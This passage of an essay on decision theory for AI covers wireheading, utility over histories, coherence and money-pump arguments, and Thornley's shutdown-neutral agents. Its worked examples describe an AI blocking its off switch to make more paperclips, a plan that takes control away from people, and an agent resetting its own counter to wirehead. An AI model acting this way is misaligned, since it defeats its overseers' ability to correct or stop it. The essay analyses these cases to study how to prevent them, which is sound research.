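The closest thing to a direct defence of the argument concerns AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a single utility for the entire sequence of actions and percepts. She pictures the original agent as maximizing the height of some bars on a screen, without connecting them to anything in its environment. She argues that a utility function can tie the agent's efforts to actual patterns in the world. She considers this strictly harder than using rewards, because someone has to know the function in advance, but also strictly safer.

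Heinisch is right that a function of the whole record can express more than a sum of rewards can. But her class of functions also includes the sum of readings and the rule that rewards rising readings, and both lead the agent into the box. The gain in safety comes from picking a good function from this larger class. Heinisch says the really hard question is how to recognize and describe the patterns we value.

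*A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a reply to Heinisch's post, assigns utility to each pair of the agent's actions and the program the world runs on. It claims that such an agent is in no danger of wireheading. Heinisch answered that someone would still have to specify which combinations of program and actions contain a delusion box, so she considered it the same problem in different words.

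The two proposals are closer than they look, because we can turn any utility for worlds into a utility for records. Write *U*(*q*, *a*) for the value of taking actions *a* in a world that runs on program *q*, and P(*q* | *h*) for the probability of that program given the complete record *h*. The value of the record is then

*V*(*h*) = Σ P(*q* | *h*) × *U*(*q*, *a*),

where Σ runs over all programs. If we average *V* over the records that a plan might produce, we get the same expected utility as if we had averaged *U* over the worlds directly. An agent that uses *V* therefore makes the same choices as one that uses *U*.

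Suppose that being on a certain summit is worth 1 to the traveller and being anywhere else is worth 0. If her record shows ten hours of climbing and then the view, she may be 99 per cent sure that she is on the summit, so *V* gives the record a value of 0.99. If it shows her programming the box and then seeing the same view, she may be only 1 per cent sure, so the value is 0.01. A cruder function that gave 1 to any record containing the view would lead her to use the box.

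Ring and Orseau's agents also show that caring about the past is not enough to prevent wireheading. Their goal-seeking agent gets credit only for its first success, so no sum of values for separate percepts can represent its goal, but it still uses the delusion box. The knowledge-seeking agent does not consistently use the box, even though its utility depends on what it learns from its inputs and not on states of the world.

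Valuing the whole path can make tampering more attractive if the agent judges the path by the values it ends up with. Heinisch concludes that an agent will wirehead whenever it can if its utility function can change and it maximizes the utility it will assign to its history in hindsight. The traveller's three days of walking are worth 8 each, and the pill would make her rate every day at 10. If she scored each day by that day's tastes, taking the pill on the third morning would raise her total from 24 to 26. If she scored the whole trip by her tastes on the last evening, the same pill would raise it to 30, because she would also rate the first two days at 10.

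### When the pleasure is real

So far the box has given false readings, and an agent could avoid it by valuing something other than those readings. In the hedonic shortcut, the box gives real pleasure and the agent values pleasure, so there is no false reading. Whether the agent chooses the box can then depend on how it combines the value of its days.

As another illustration, suppose that a day in a pleasure box is worth 1 and a day of active life is worth 0.8. Someone who adds up the days prefers three days in the box, by 3 to 2.4. Now suppose she thinks that each repetition of an identical day counts for half as much as the day before. Three identical days in the box are then worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. The days of her active life all differ, so they are still worth 2.4, and she turns the box down. (Her pleasure in the box does not fade. If it did, a sum of daily pleasures would already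 take that into account.)

How much this protects her depends on how strongly she dislikes repetition and how long she will stay. If each repeated day keeps 90 per cent of the value of the one before, the box is better for stays of up to five days and worse for longer ones, because identical days can never be worth more than 10 in total. If she can leave, even the stricter rule does not keep her out entirely, because one day in the box followed by two active days is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, while three active days are worth 2.4.

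That plan assumes she would want to leave. *Are wireheads happy?* points out that a person can want something without liking it, and that wanting is easier to produce, because pleasure requires several sites in the brain to act together. Someone with a wire in her brain might therefore want very badly to keep the current running without being happy. If so, the day in the box would not be worth 1, and adding up each day's pleasures would also count against it.

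If a better box offers a different pleasure each day, the dislike of repetition no longer counts against it, and three days in it are worth 3 again. A more demanding rule might require the pleasures to build towards a climax, but the box could meet that too. As with readings, a box that can produce any sequence of feelings can produce whichever sequence the rule ranks highest. So a holistic rule about feelings keeps an agent out of crude boxes only. To refuse every possible box, she would have to care about something besides how her life feels.

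### How the result came about

She might care how her successes come about, as Velleman's politician does when he prefers the election victory to the lottery win. An artificial agent could have a similar requirement, so that a result counts only if the agent's work produced it in an acceptable way.

*Consequentialism & corrigibility* distinguishes preferences about future states of the world from all other preferences. An agent that cares only about the state it ends up in is indifferent to how it gets there. Heinisch describes an agent that gets its reward whenever a human called Bob pushes a button. The agent could do what Bob wants, threaten him, deceive him or get someone else to take his place. If Bob pushes the button because of a threat, the record that he pushed it is still accurate, so making the agent care about whether he really pushed it would not help. It would help to require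 that Bob push it freely, because he is satisfied.

Path-dependent values are useful when an agent cares how a result comes about, and some of them have to be holistic. Suppose a traveller wants to climb a mountain on foot over two days, staying overnight at a hut. If she walked to the hut on Monday, walking to the summit on Tuesday completes the climb. If she took a cable car to the hut, the same walk on Tuesday does not give her what she wanted. The value of Tuesday depends on Monday, so adding separate values for the two days cannot express her goal unless Tuesday's state includes how she reached the hut. A sum is enough when the method and the result belong to the same step. For example, it can give no credit to any step in which the agent threatens Bob and gets him to push the button.

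The requirement must also be strict. Suppose a summit is worth 1 however the traveller reaches it, and another 0.5 if she climbs it on foot. In three days she can climb one mountain or visit three by cable car. The climb is worth 1.5 and the cable car trips 3, so she takes the cable cars. To rule out cable cars for any number of summits, she has to give summits reached by cable car no value. Roff suggests that it may be simpler to limit an AI system's actions than to repair the theory of what it maximizes. She borrows J. L. Mackie's idea of devices to counter specific evils.

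Both constraints and requirements need an account of which methods are acceptable. If a designer lists the forbidden methods, an agent that would gain from a forbidden result will look for a method missing from the list. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* makes this point about penalties for wireheading, which would have to be perfect because the agent would exploit any flaw. If the designer lists the permitted methods instead, an omission would do less harm, but the agent could not use a good method that nobody had thought of. Either way, the requirement has to apply to what actually happened, not to what the agent's instruments show. Otherwise, a delusion box could satisfy it by showing ten hours of climbing before the view from the summit.

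### Tampering with memory and records

To tell whether a requirement about the past was met, an agent has only its memory and records such as logs and photographs. AIXI and similar models give the agent a perfect memory of everything it has done and received. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it.

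An agent that cares about its past differs from one that cares about having certain memories when someone offers to change those memories. This holds even if everything they know about the past is in their present memory and records, so that their choices can depend only on these. Suppose the traveller has stolen £100 and can take a drug that will make her remember earning it, and someone offers to destroy all other evidence of the theft. Afterwards she might behave just like someone who had earned the money. If she cares about her memories, she has a reason to accept. But if she cares about whether she earned the money, the drug does nothing for her, because she knows when she decides that she will still have stolen it.

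An agent that values its actual history therefore has no reason to falsify its memory to feel successful. It can still be harmed if someone else falsifies its memory or if its memory fails, and a holistic agent is more exposed to this than an additive one. For example, the agent that values true results and wants them to improve might have results of 0.6 on the first day and 0.7 on the second. On the third day it can do a safe job that yields 0.75, or a risky one that is equally likely to yield 1 or 0.6. The safe job keeps the sequence rising and makes the history worth 2.05. The risky job makes it worth 2.3 if it goes well and 0.95 if it goes badly, an average of 1.625, so the agent takes the safe job.

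Suppose someone has altered the agent's memory of the first day's result from 0.6 to 0.9. The agent now believes that its results have already fallen and that its history will be worth only half the sum whatever it does. It calculates that the safe job gives 1.175 and the risky one 1.2, so it takes the risky one and loses 0.425 in expected value. An additive agent would take the risky job with either memory, since 0.8 is more than 0.75 and the first day's result adds the same amount to both options. False memories could still mislead the additive agent about how the world works, but a false figure for a past day would not affect its choice.

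Orseau and Ring also show that when an agent's memory is part of the world, there are environments in which only truly random behaviour is optimal. In a simple example of our own, the traveller has two days, a walk and a museum visit are each worth 5, and doing both adds a bonus of 6. Overnight she forgets everything, and she can't tell the first day from the second. Any fixed rule makes her do the same thing on both days, which is worth 10. If she tosses a coin each morning, she has an even chance of the bonus, and her expected value rises to 13. A diary would let her do both activities for certain, which is worth 16, but only if nobody had changed what she wrote. Orseau and Ring warn in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an agent may tend towards highly risky behaviour if it does not recognize that something outside it might alter its memory.

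Records matter even more if a designer builds a holistic value into an agent through state augmentation. To reproduce the dislike of repetition, the designer could add a counter of consecutive identical days in the pleasure box to the agent's state, then give a reward of 1 on the first day, 0.5 on the second and 0.25 on the third. The taste for improvement is slightly harder to reproduce. The agent could receive half of each day's result that day and the other half on the last day if the state shows that every day improved on the one before.

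These agents add up rewards step by step, but if their records are accurate, they make the same choices as holistic agents, which value whole histories. This undermines the contrast between the argument's two premises. If a holistic agent turns down the pleasure box, so does an additive agent with the right counter. On Velleman's view, these rewards need not measure how good each day was, but that doesn't affect the agent's choices.

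However, the counter is now part of the world, and the agent's reward depends on it. An agent built to maximize that reward can spend every day in the box and reset the counter to zero each night. Over three days it then receives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the rule against repetition no longer discourages it from staying. If its utility depended on how many identical days it had actually spent there, resetting the counter would gain it nothing, because three days in the box would still be worth 1.75.

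## Whether a capable agent must maximize expected utility

Every agent discussed so far has a utility function over readings, states of the world or whole histories. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet their four axioms ranks gambles by expected utility, but their theorem gives no reason to expect a real agent to meet the axioms. *Coherence arguments* are meant to supply that reason by showing that an agent which breaks an axiom will make choices that are worse by its own preferences. If capable agents avoid such choices, we can expect them to act as if they maximized expected utility, however their designers built them.

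### Paying to travel in a circle

Suppose a traveller in San Francisco would rather be in San Jose. Once there she would rather be in Berkeley, and in Berkeley she would rather be in San Francisco. Each journey costs $50, and each time she thinks the move is worth the fare. After three journeys she is back in San Francisco with $150 less, ready to set off again. Decision theorists use the term *money pump* for a series of trades like this, in which each trade looks good to the agent but the whole series is a sure loss.

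The traveller's preferences break the transitivity axiom. Her plan is also *dominated*, because she could have stayed in San Francisco and kept the $150. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, credits Steve Omohundro with a version of this example involving taxi rides. The entry broadly describes a coherence theorem as stating that an agent must be following dominated strategies if no consistent ranking fits its behaviour.

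In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) divides the argument about advanced AI into three claims and rejects each of them: that money pumps exist for every axiom, that advanced AI will avoid them, and that knowing a system acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do. The claim about prediction matters most here, because it depends on whether utility attaches to states or to histories.

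### End states and whole histories

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the circular journey to show this. If the traveller cares only about where she is and how much money she has, the journey is a waste, even if she adds up the value of each night rather than counting only where she ends up. Suppose the value she places on a given city doesn't change from night to night. Three nights in her favourite city are then worth at least as much as one night in each of the three, and she can reach her favourite for one fare at most. She therefore spends at least $100 more than she needs to.

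But if she enjoys travelling in a circle, she has paid $150 for a trip she wanted. Steven Byrnes makes the same point in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* about a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another. The customer is wasting his money if, as we assume, he cares which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen.

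Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that we can defend any behaviour in this way. For any rule for choosing actions, however foolish, we can give a history a utility of 1 if the agent follows the rule at every step and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the rule is then certain to get the maximum utility, so it maximizes expected utility. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes such a function. Bales gets the same result by adding dates to the outcomes. An agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may value a banana most at time 1, a carrot most at time 2 and an apple most at time 3.

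The coherence argument shows that the circular traveller is making a mistake only if we assume that she cares about nothing but end states. If her utility can depend on the whole history, no behaviour counts as a mistake. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't determine whether outcomes should be end states or whole histories, because it applies to any set of outcomes.

Preferences over histories can still break the axioms. The taxi firm that wanted the highest profit subject to a safety condition broke the independence axiom, and we could discover this by asking it about enough gambles. But Ngo points out that the theorem concerns an agent's preferences at a single time, including its preferences between gambles it will never face. An observer sees only the choices the agent makes along one history.

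Requiring agents to care only about states doesn't solve the problem either. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. In any given year, the state of the world may contain no reliable record of whether someone read it in earlier years. Shah gives the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. These goals are reasonable, so an argument that counted them as incoherent would be a bad guide to capable agents.

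Ngo finds that observed behaviour rules out very little even when only states count. If the agent is indifferent between all states, any choice is as good as any other. If we don't know its beliefs, strange enough beliefs can justify whatever it does. And the traveller never returns to the same state, because she comes back older and with memories of the trip. No axiom requires her to ignore such differences, though we normally do.

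### Restricting what utility can depend on

Defenders of coherence arguments reply that these arguments become informative again once we restrict the utility function. John Wentworth and David Lorell give a simple case in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). Their agent moves through a world in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, and only the state at a fixed final time has value.

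To see how this restricts behaviour, suppose our traveller can move freely between her three cities. Her rule is to go from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley, and from Berkeley to San Francisco. If she is in San Francisco before the last step, she ends in San Jose although she could have ended anywhere, so her rule is optimal only if San Jose is at least as good as the other two. By the same reasoning, Berkeley and San Francisco must each be at least as good as the others. Her rule is therefore optimal only if all three cities are equally good, in which case every rule is optimal.

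The result is stronger if we add the $50 fares and count her money as part of the final state. If she would still leave San Francisco on the last step, then San Jose with $50 less must be at least as good as San Francisco. Berkeley with $100 less must be at least as good as that, and San Francisco with $150 less must be at least as good as Berkeley with $100 less. No utility function that values money can satisfy all three conditions. But the result depends on what she would do from every city. If we saw only one trip, we could still suppose she wanted to end up in San Francisco $150 poorer.

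The toy theorem has an exception when the agent always starts in the same state and only one route leads to each later state. Every path is then the best way to reach its end state, so we can explain any path by supposing that the agent wanted to end there. Including the whole past in the state gives any environment this tree shape, so it also removes the restriction that makes the theorem informative.

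As far as anyone can measure, different sequences of actions can lead to the same state. For example, an agent that cared only about what a ledger showed in 2050 could act however it liked for 25 years and then alter the ledger. In principle, the real world may still be tree-shaped, because every act leaves some trace in the positions of air molecules. A wish never to tell a lie could then be an enormously complicated wish about the air in 2050. But the toy theorem assumes that the agent sees the entire state, and no agent can observe all those molecules.

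*Coherence of caches and agents* also gets a real constraint by counting only long-term utility. Suppose an agent stores a rating of 5 for Berkeley and 3 for San Jose, and from Berkeley it can only go to San Jose. If only where it ends up counts, being in Berkeley can't be better than being in San Jose, so the ratings are inconsistent. If we can also reward individual steps, a reward of 2 for leaving Berkeley makes them consistent. With enough freedom to choose such rewards, we could explain any set of stored ratings.

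These results show what follows if an agent cares about long-term outcomes, but not that it does. A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* asks why we should expect a superintelligence to have a utility function from the restricted set. The commenter complains that people move from the safe claim that some utility function fits an agent to the alarming claim that the agent maximizes something like its stock of resources.

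Another commenter, replying to Ngo, suggests treating histories as one outcome if no process that might shape an agent would select for one over another. Evolution, a training program or a company might select robots by whether they build cars, but not by which of two random sequences they twitch in. If those two sequences count as the same outcome, no utility function can rank one above the other. Ngo answers that this relies on facts about which goals agents are likely to have, and that coherence theorems don't add much once we argue from such facts.

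Bales mentions simplicity as another possible restriction. Simple utility functions may be easier to compute, and successful agents may generally favour simple things. This would exclude functions that reward one particular random sequence. If the traveller chooses at random between two destinations a hundred times, specifying a function that rewards only her exact sequence takes about a hundred bits. But "always go round in a circle" is also a short description, so simplicity doesn't rule out the behaviour that the argument was supposed to expose.

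### Agents that care about more than the result

Byrnes accepts that powerful AI systems will have preferences about the distant future, because he doubts that a system without them could invent things or carry out long plans. But he denies that these have to be a system's only preferences. People also have preferences that aren't about the distant future, and they have still invented rocket engines.

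His main example is *corrigibility*, by which he means that an AI doesn't resist when people shut it down or change its goals, doesn't try to bring about its own shutdown, and repairs a broken off switch. He thinks preferences purely about future states are a poor fit for this. An AI that wanted people to end up in control could take control now and give it back much later. Wanting people to *remain* in control would rule this out, because that preference is about the whole course of events.

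Byrnes sketches an AI that gives each plan two scores, one for how many paperclips it will eventually produce and one for how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control. The AI then combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks the best plan. It also has a reason to keep the second score, since a plan to remove it would do badly on that score.

How the AI combines the scores matters, as it did for the mountaineer who could visit more summits by cable car. Suppose one plan scores 0.9 for paperclips and 0 for keeping people in control, and another scores 0.5 and 1. If the AI adds the scores with a weight of 0.8 for paperclips and 0.2 for control, the first plan gets 0.72 and the second 0.6, so the AI chooses the first and takes control away from people. Requiring a minimum control score above 0 would exclude that plan, whatever the weights.

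Byrnes expects an AI with both preferences to produce fewer paperclips than one that cares only about paperclips, because any constraint would reduce output. He doesn't claim to have solved the hard part, which is getting an AI to learn what "remain in control" means and to apply it in unfamiliar situations. A commenter objects that the proposal is too vague to assess until someone formalizes it for a simple environment. Another points out that earlier work on corrigibility used utility functions over histories, so moving from states to histories is not enough by itself.

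### Preferences with gaps

So far we have assumed that the agent can compare any two outcomes, as the completeness axiom requires. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates what happens if it can't with three flavours of ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with the chips to mint without them. Her preferences have a gap between pistachio and mint, because if she were merely indifferent, adding the chips would make her prefer the mint to the pistachio.

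Such a person may seem open to exploitation. Suppose she has mint with chocolate chips. She might agree to swap it for pistachio and then swap the pistachio for plain mint, since each time she doesn't prefer what she has to what she's offered. She would end up with something worse than she started with.

Wentworth models agents with such gaps as committees of *subagents*. Each subagent has its own utility function, and the committee accepts a trade only if at least one member gains and none loses. Suppose our traveller has one subagent that cares about walks and another about museums. The table shows how they rate four holidays.

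| Holiday | Walks | Museums |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 3 |
| Coast | 6 | 4 |
| City | 4 | 6 |
| Better coast | 7 | 4 |

She starts with the basic holiday, and where she ends up depends on the order of the offers. If someone offers her the coast first, she takes it and then refuses the city, because her score for walks would fall. If the city comes first, she takes it and then refuses the coast.

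No single utility function over the four holidays fits these choices. She won't swap the coast for the city or the city for the coast, so the two would need equal utility. She would gladly swap the coast for the better coast, so the better coast would need higher utility than the city. But if she has the city, she refuses the better coast because it has fewer museums.

Nobody can run a money pump on this committee. Every trade it accepts raises at least one score and lowers none, so no series of trades can bring it back to a worse version of something it had before. It can still miss gains. Suppose she will receive one of two offers with equal probability. One adds 5 to her score for walks and takes 1 from museums, and the other does the reverse. The committee refuses both. If the subagents had agreed in advance to accept whichever offer came, each would have expected to gain ½ × 5 − ½ ×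 1 = 2. This gives them a reason to agree on a fixed exchange rate between walks and museums. A committee that always applied that rate would maximize a single sum, and its preferences would no longer have gaps.

This pressure towards complete preferences depends on the subagents being able to bind the committee before they know which offer will come, and on the subagents staying the same. One critic of the model objects that people are not fixed committees, because their preferences change over time and carry different weight in different situations.

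Thornley argues that no coherence theorem shows that an agent with incomplete preferences must follow a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness. The ice-cream eater can protect herself by remembering what she has given up and never accepting anything worse. After swapping mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, she refuses plain mint. Philosophers call making a plan and sticking to it *resolute choice*.

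Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a 2022 book on money pumps, considers resolute choice irrational because it makes a preference between two options depend on the past. Thornley replies that this doesn't matter to someone designing an agent, as long as a resolute agent is possible. A person who values whole histories, like Velleman's politician, can also reject Gustafsson's premise. If the ice-cream eater cares about not ending up with less than she gave away, "plain mint after giving up the chocolate chips" is a different outcome from "plain mint", even though the two may taste the same.

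Bales instead aims to predict how advanced AI will behave. He suspects that a money-pump argument for completeness works for this purpose, but he doesn't defend the claim in detail.

### No preference about when to stop

In 2025, Thornley proposed putting gaps in an agent's preferences to prevent it from resisting shutdown. The agent would have preferences only between histories of the same length, where length means the number of steps before shutdown. It could prefer a ten-step history with more paperclips to one with fewer, but it would have no preference between any ten-step history and any twenty-step history, however good or bad either was. Thornley defines an agent as preferring an option if it reliably chooses it, and as having no preference if it chooses at random.

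The gap has to remain however much one history is improved. If the agent were indifferent between a short history and a long one, adding one paperclip to the long one would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Thornley proves that the proposed preferences, together with some further conditions, make the agent maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each history length is. The agent then behaves like an ordinary maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down.

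Suppose, for example, that an AI makes 4 paperclips if it shuts down early and 10 if it shuts down late. The two are equally likely unless the AI interferes. It can use up the material for one paperclip to block the off switch, which reduces the chance of an early shutdown to 10 per cent. An ordinary maximizer expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7 paperclips if it leaves the switch alone and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 if it blocks the switch, so it blocks it. Thornley's agent compares histories of the same length. Blocking the switch would give it 3 paperclips instead of 4 if it shut down early and 9 instead of 10 if it shut down late, so it leaves the switch alone.

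This works because the agent has to give up something to block the switch. If it gave up nothing, the comparison at each length would be a tie, and the agent would have no reason to leave the switch alone. The agent is also neutral about accidents, so it won't give up a paperclip to protect itself from a power cut, although its owners might want it to.

To train such an agent, Thornley gives it less reward when it keeps choosing histories of the same length, and makes sure it can't remember which lengths it chose before. The agent then does best by choosing between lengths at random. Thornley and his co-authors report that the method worked well for simple reinforcement-learning agents. That doesn't settle whether it would work for more capable ones, but the proposal is a counterexample to the idea that useful agents need complete preferences, because the agent still pursues goals effectively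 at each length.

### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the trouble

Bales also doubts that a money pump exists for every axiom. Nobody has found one for continuity. Suppose an agent would never accept any risk of some outcome, however small, in exchange for a benefit. The agent would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent chance of that outcome, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. The agent isn't certain to lose anything by this, even if it looks foolish, since it might have avoided the outcome only because it paid. An AI that assigned infinite badness to the suffering of infinitely many people would behave this way. Bales suggests that we could drop continuity and use a weaker theory, or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

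Nor is it clear that capable agents will avoid all the money pumps that do exist. Company boards often decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences go round in a circle even though each member's are consistent. Boards keep voting this way in a competitive world, so either nobody exploits them much or voting has benefits that make up for it. (A board can decline to hold another vote, however. A program that made thousands of trades a day might be easier to exploit.)

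Satisfying the axioms also gives an agent only limited protection against exploitation. A fraudster can cheat a consistent agent by lying to it, and an investor who knows more about the market can profit at its expense. Developers may protect an AI better by teaching it about finance than by removing the last inconsistency in its preferences. Exact maximization also takes too much computation when the agent's model of the world is detailed.

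An AI with inconsistent preferences might even avoid making its successor consistent. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor has to lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C instead, it would pay to exchange C for A, and the original AI would regard this as paying to make things worse.

Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation pushes AI systems towards maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to take advantage of them. This seems a fair estimate of what money pumps can show. The pressure need not produce an exact maximizer, and what it leads a system to do depends on what the system values. An AI that cared about how it achieved its results would face pressure to pursue those values consistently, but not to give them up.

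### Agents without a single goal

Some critics doubt that a capable mind would have a fixed goal. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel discussed a machine that would maximize its utility by rearranging every molecule in the universe into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser then directed the Singularity Institute, which studied the safety of advanced AI, and Goertzel ran a company trying to build it.

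Goertzel doubted that such a machine was possible. Pursuing an explicit goal takes much more computation than other intelligent processes, so he thought a real mind might have to rely partly on implicit goals. These interact with the world in complicated ways and might carry the mind away from some goals and towards others. He suspected it would drift away from its Mickey Mouse goal, though he admitted that he had no rigorous argument.

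His doubt applies to machines that consult an explicit goal before they act. The weaker claim, that a machine behaves *as if* it maximized expected utility, could still be true of a mind made up entirely of habits. Goertzel later argued in *Open-Ended Motivations* that no open-ended intelligence would cover the universe with paperclips, because doing so would destroy its individuality. He allowed that a paperclip maximizer might still be possible, but he would class it with atom bombs rather than general intelligences, which doesn't make it any less dangerous.

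Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a fuller account of minds without a single goal. He describes the values of living things as a large collection of selectors that evolved at different times and respond to different things. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, and fear makes it run when a twig cracks. Heylighen argues that nothing in the organism combines these responses into one measure of utility. People eat freely when hungry and remember their diet when not, and he considers such inconsistency useful because it lets them adapt to changing circumstances.

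The dieter's choices don't necessarily break the axioms. If being hungry is part of the outcome, one utility function can rank the meal above the diet when she is hungry and below it when she isn't. For Heylighen, who is more concerned with how a mind could work in practice, this may only confirm how easily a utility function can fit any behaviour.

Heylighen's main argument is that no physical system could find the action with the highest utility in a realistic world. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. Outside chess, there is no limit to what might happen next. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for rust, termites, earthquakes and software bugs, and then for the effects of each plan on all the others. Heylighen thinks intelligent systems cope by using many learned values to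 direct their attention to what is relevant. He concludes that an AI with one overriding goal would be too inflexible to threaten humanity.

The calculation rules out exhaustive search, but an agent can pursue one goal without it. Chess programs beat the best human players by examining a tiny share of the possible move sequences and estimating which positions are promising. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts usually depend on knowledge of a particular field and may not carry over to others. That makes a general-purpose maximizer harder to build, but an agent could learn many shortcuts from experience and use them all for the same goal.

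Heylighen also argues that language models take on human values along with human knowledge, since both are in the texts they learn from. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. This is a reason to expect decent behaviour in familiar situations. But further training can change what a model does, as it did in the cheating experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

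In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser replies to Goertzel that an intelligent system will usually preserve its goals. His reason is that such a system makes plans to achieve its final goals, whatever they are, and keeping those goals normally helps it achieve them. He therefore doesn't see why a machine would decide that its goal was stupid and replace it.

Goertzel objected that being useful for many goals doesn't make a strategy likely in practice. He thought the argument applied to agents that had evolved in competition with each other, but not necessarily to carefully engineered ones. A commenter on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* answered that the tendency to preserve goals follows from what it means to have a goal and act intelligently, whether or not the agent evolved.

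The commenter is right about agents that judge every change by their present goals and foresee its effects, like the realistic agent that Everitt, Filan and colleagues described. But Goertzel doubted whether a real mind has that much control over itself. A person may want to keep loving coastal walks and still lose the taste for them after a winter indoors, because her habits can change without her deciding to change them.

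## When value depends on what might have happened

Expected path utility assigns a number to each possible history and averages the numbers. A history's number can depend on anything that happens in it, but not on what might have happened instead. Yet people sometimes judge a result partly by those alternatives, and some of their reasons seem reasonable.

### One treat and two children

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond compared giving a good to one of two people with tossing a coin for it. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, adapted this into a story about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She thinks it equally good for either child to have the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one of them herself. When Abigail wins the toss, the mother gives her the treat and doesn't toss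 again.

This seems to break the independence axiom. The mother is indifferent between Abigail getting the treat (A) and Benjamin getting it (B), so by independence she must stay indifferent if we mix each outcome half and half with A. An even chance of A or B is then as good as an even chance of A or A, which is just A, so she should have no reason to toss the coin. No choice of utilities for A and B makes the toss better than both. If each is worth 1, the toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and if she slightly favoured Abigail, the toss would be worth less than A.

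In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson explain her preference by supposing that a chance of getting something can be valuable in itself, and that an even chance is worth more than half as much as the thing. For example, suppose a chance *p* of the treat is worth √*p* to a child. An even chance is then worth about 0.71 to each child, or 1.41 in total, compared with 1 if the mother picks one of them.

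Benjamin might complain that if a minute ago tossing the coin was better than giving Abigail the treat, it must still be better now. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that another toss would undo the fairness of the original one. If the mother tosses again only when Abigail wins, Benjamin's overall chance of getting the treat is ¾ and Abigail's is ¼. Another answer is that the treat belongs to Abigail once she has won it.

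Many people do toss again, in effect. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) studied how people divide lottery tickets between two households. People tend to give all ten blue tickets to one household when that evens out the chances. But after learning that the winning ticket is blue, most want to split the blue tickets equally. Judged from before the color was known, that split gives the household that would have received no blue tickets a three-in-four chance of winning.

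### Putting the toss into the outcome

John Broome (*Weighing Goods*, 1991) replies that the example describes the outcomes in too little detail. Getting a treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it because your mother picked you. If the fair version is worth 1 and the other 0.8, whichever child gets the treat, then tossing has an expected utility of 1 and picking a child has 0.8. With the outcomes described this way, the mother's preference for tossing satisfies the independence axiom.

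Valuing whole histories lets us distinguish a history with a toss from one without, but the toss is fair only if it gives Benjamin a chance of getting the treat. If the coin had two heads, or the mother had meant to give Abigail the treat on tails as well, Benjamin would have had no chance, yet the visible events would be the same: the mother tosses a coin, it lands heads and Abigail gets the treat. So the description has to include what would have happened on tails, and a sequence of states and actions contains that fact only if we write it into the states.

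The danger is that someone can excuse any preference by redescribing its objects. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences go round in a circle. But Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, which doesn't apply when the alternative is Rome. If we count these as two different ways of staying at home, he has four options and a consistent ranking:

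1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering.

If every such distinction is allowed, the transitivity axiom forbids nothing. Broome considers two remedies. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction but require indifference where the difference gives no reason for a preference. Under either remedy, the mother is not irrational if fairness is a good reason for her preference, and Maurice's case depends on whether it is rational to mind looking like a coward.

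Both remedies make some preferences irrational in themselves. This is unwelcome to philosophers who follow David Hume in holding that any consistent preferences are acceptable. James Dreier tried to help them with a test in which Maurice considers a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome. If he prefers to stay at home, he really cares about what he turned down. Mamou objects that people whose preferences seem just as reasonable can fail the test. His example is Mauricette, who has the same circle of preferences because being in Rome makes her homesick whenever she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would choose home over mountaineering in Dreier's test.

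Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description that captures what matters to the agent, and that we need a separate theory to judge the description. In practice, the axioms can again rule out some choices if we settle the description before looking at the choices. If the mother tells us that only equal chances matter, she shouldn't care whether she uses a coin or a die, and she should see no value in tossing a two-headed coin, but we could find that her choices don't fit this.

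### Allais's lotteries

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a challenge to expected utility that does not involve fairness. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets, and four lotteries pay as follows.

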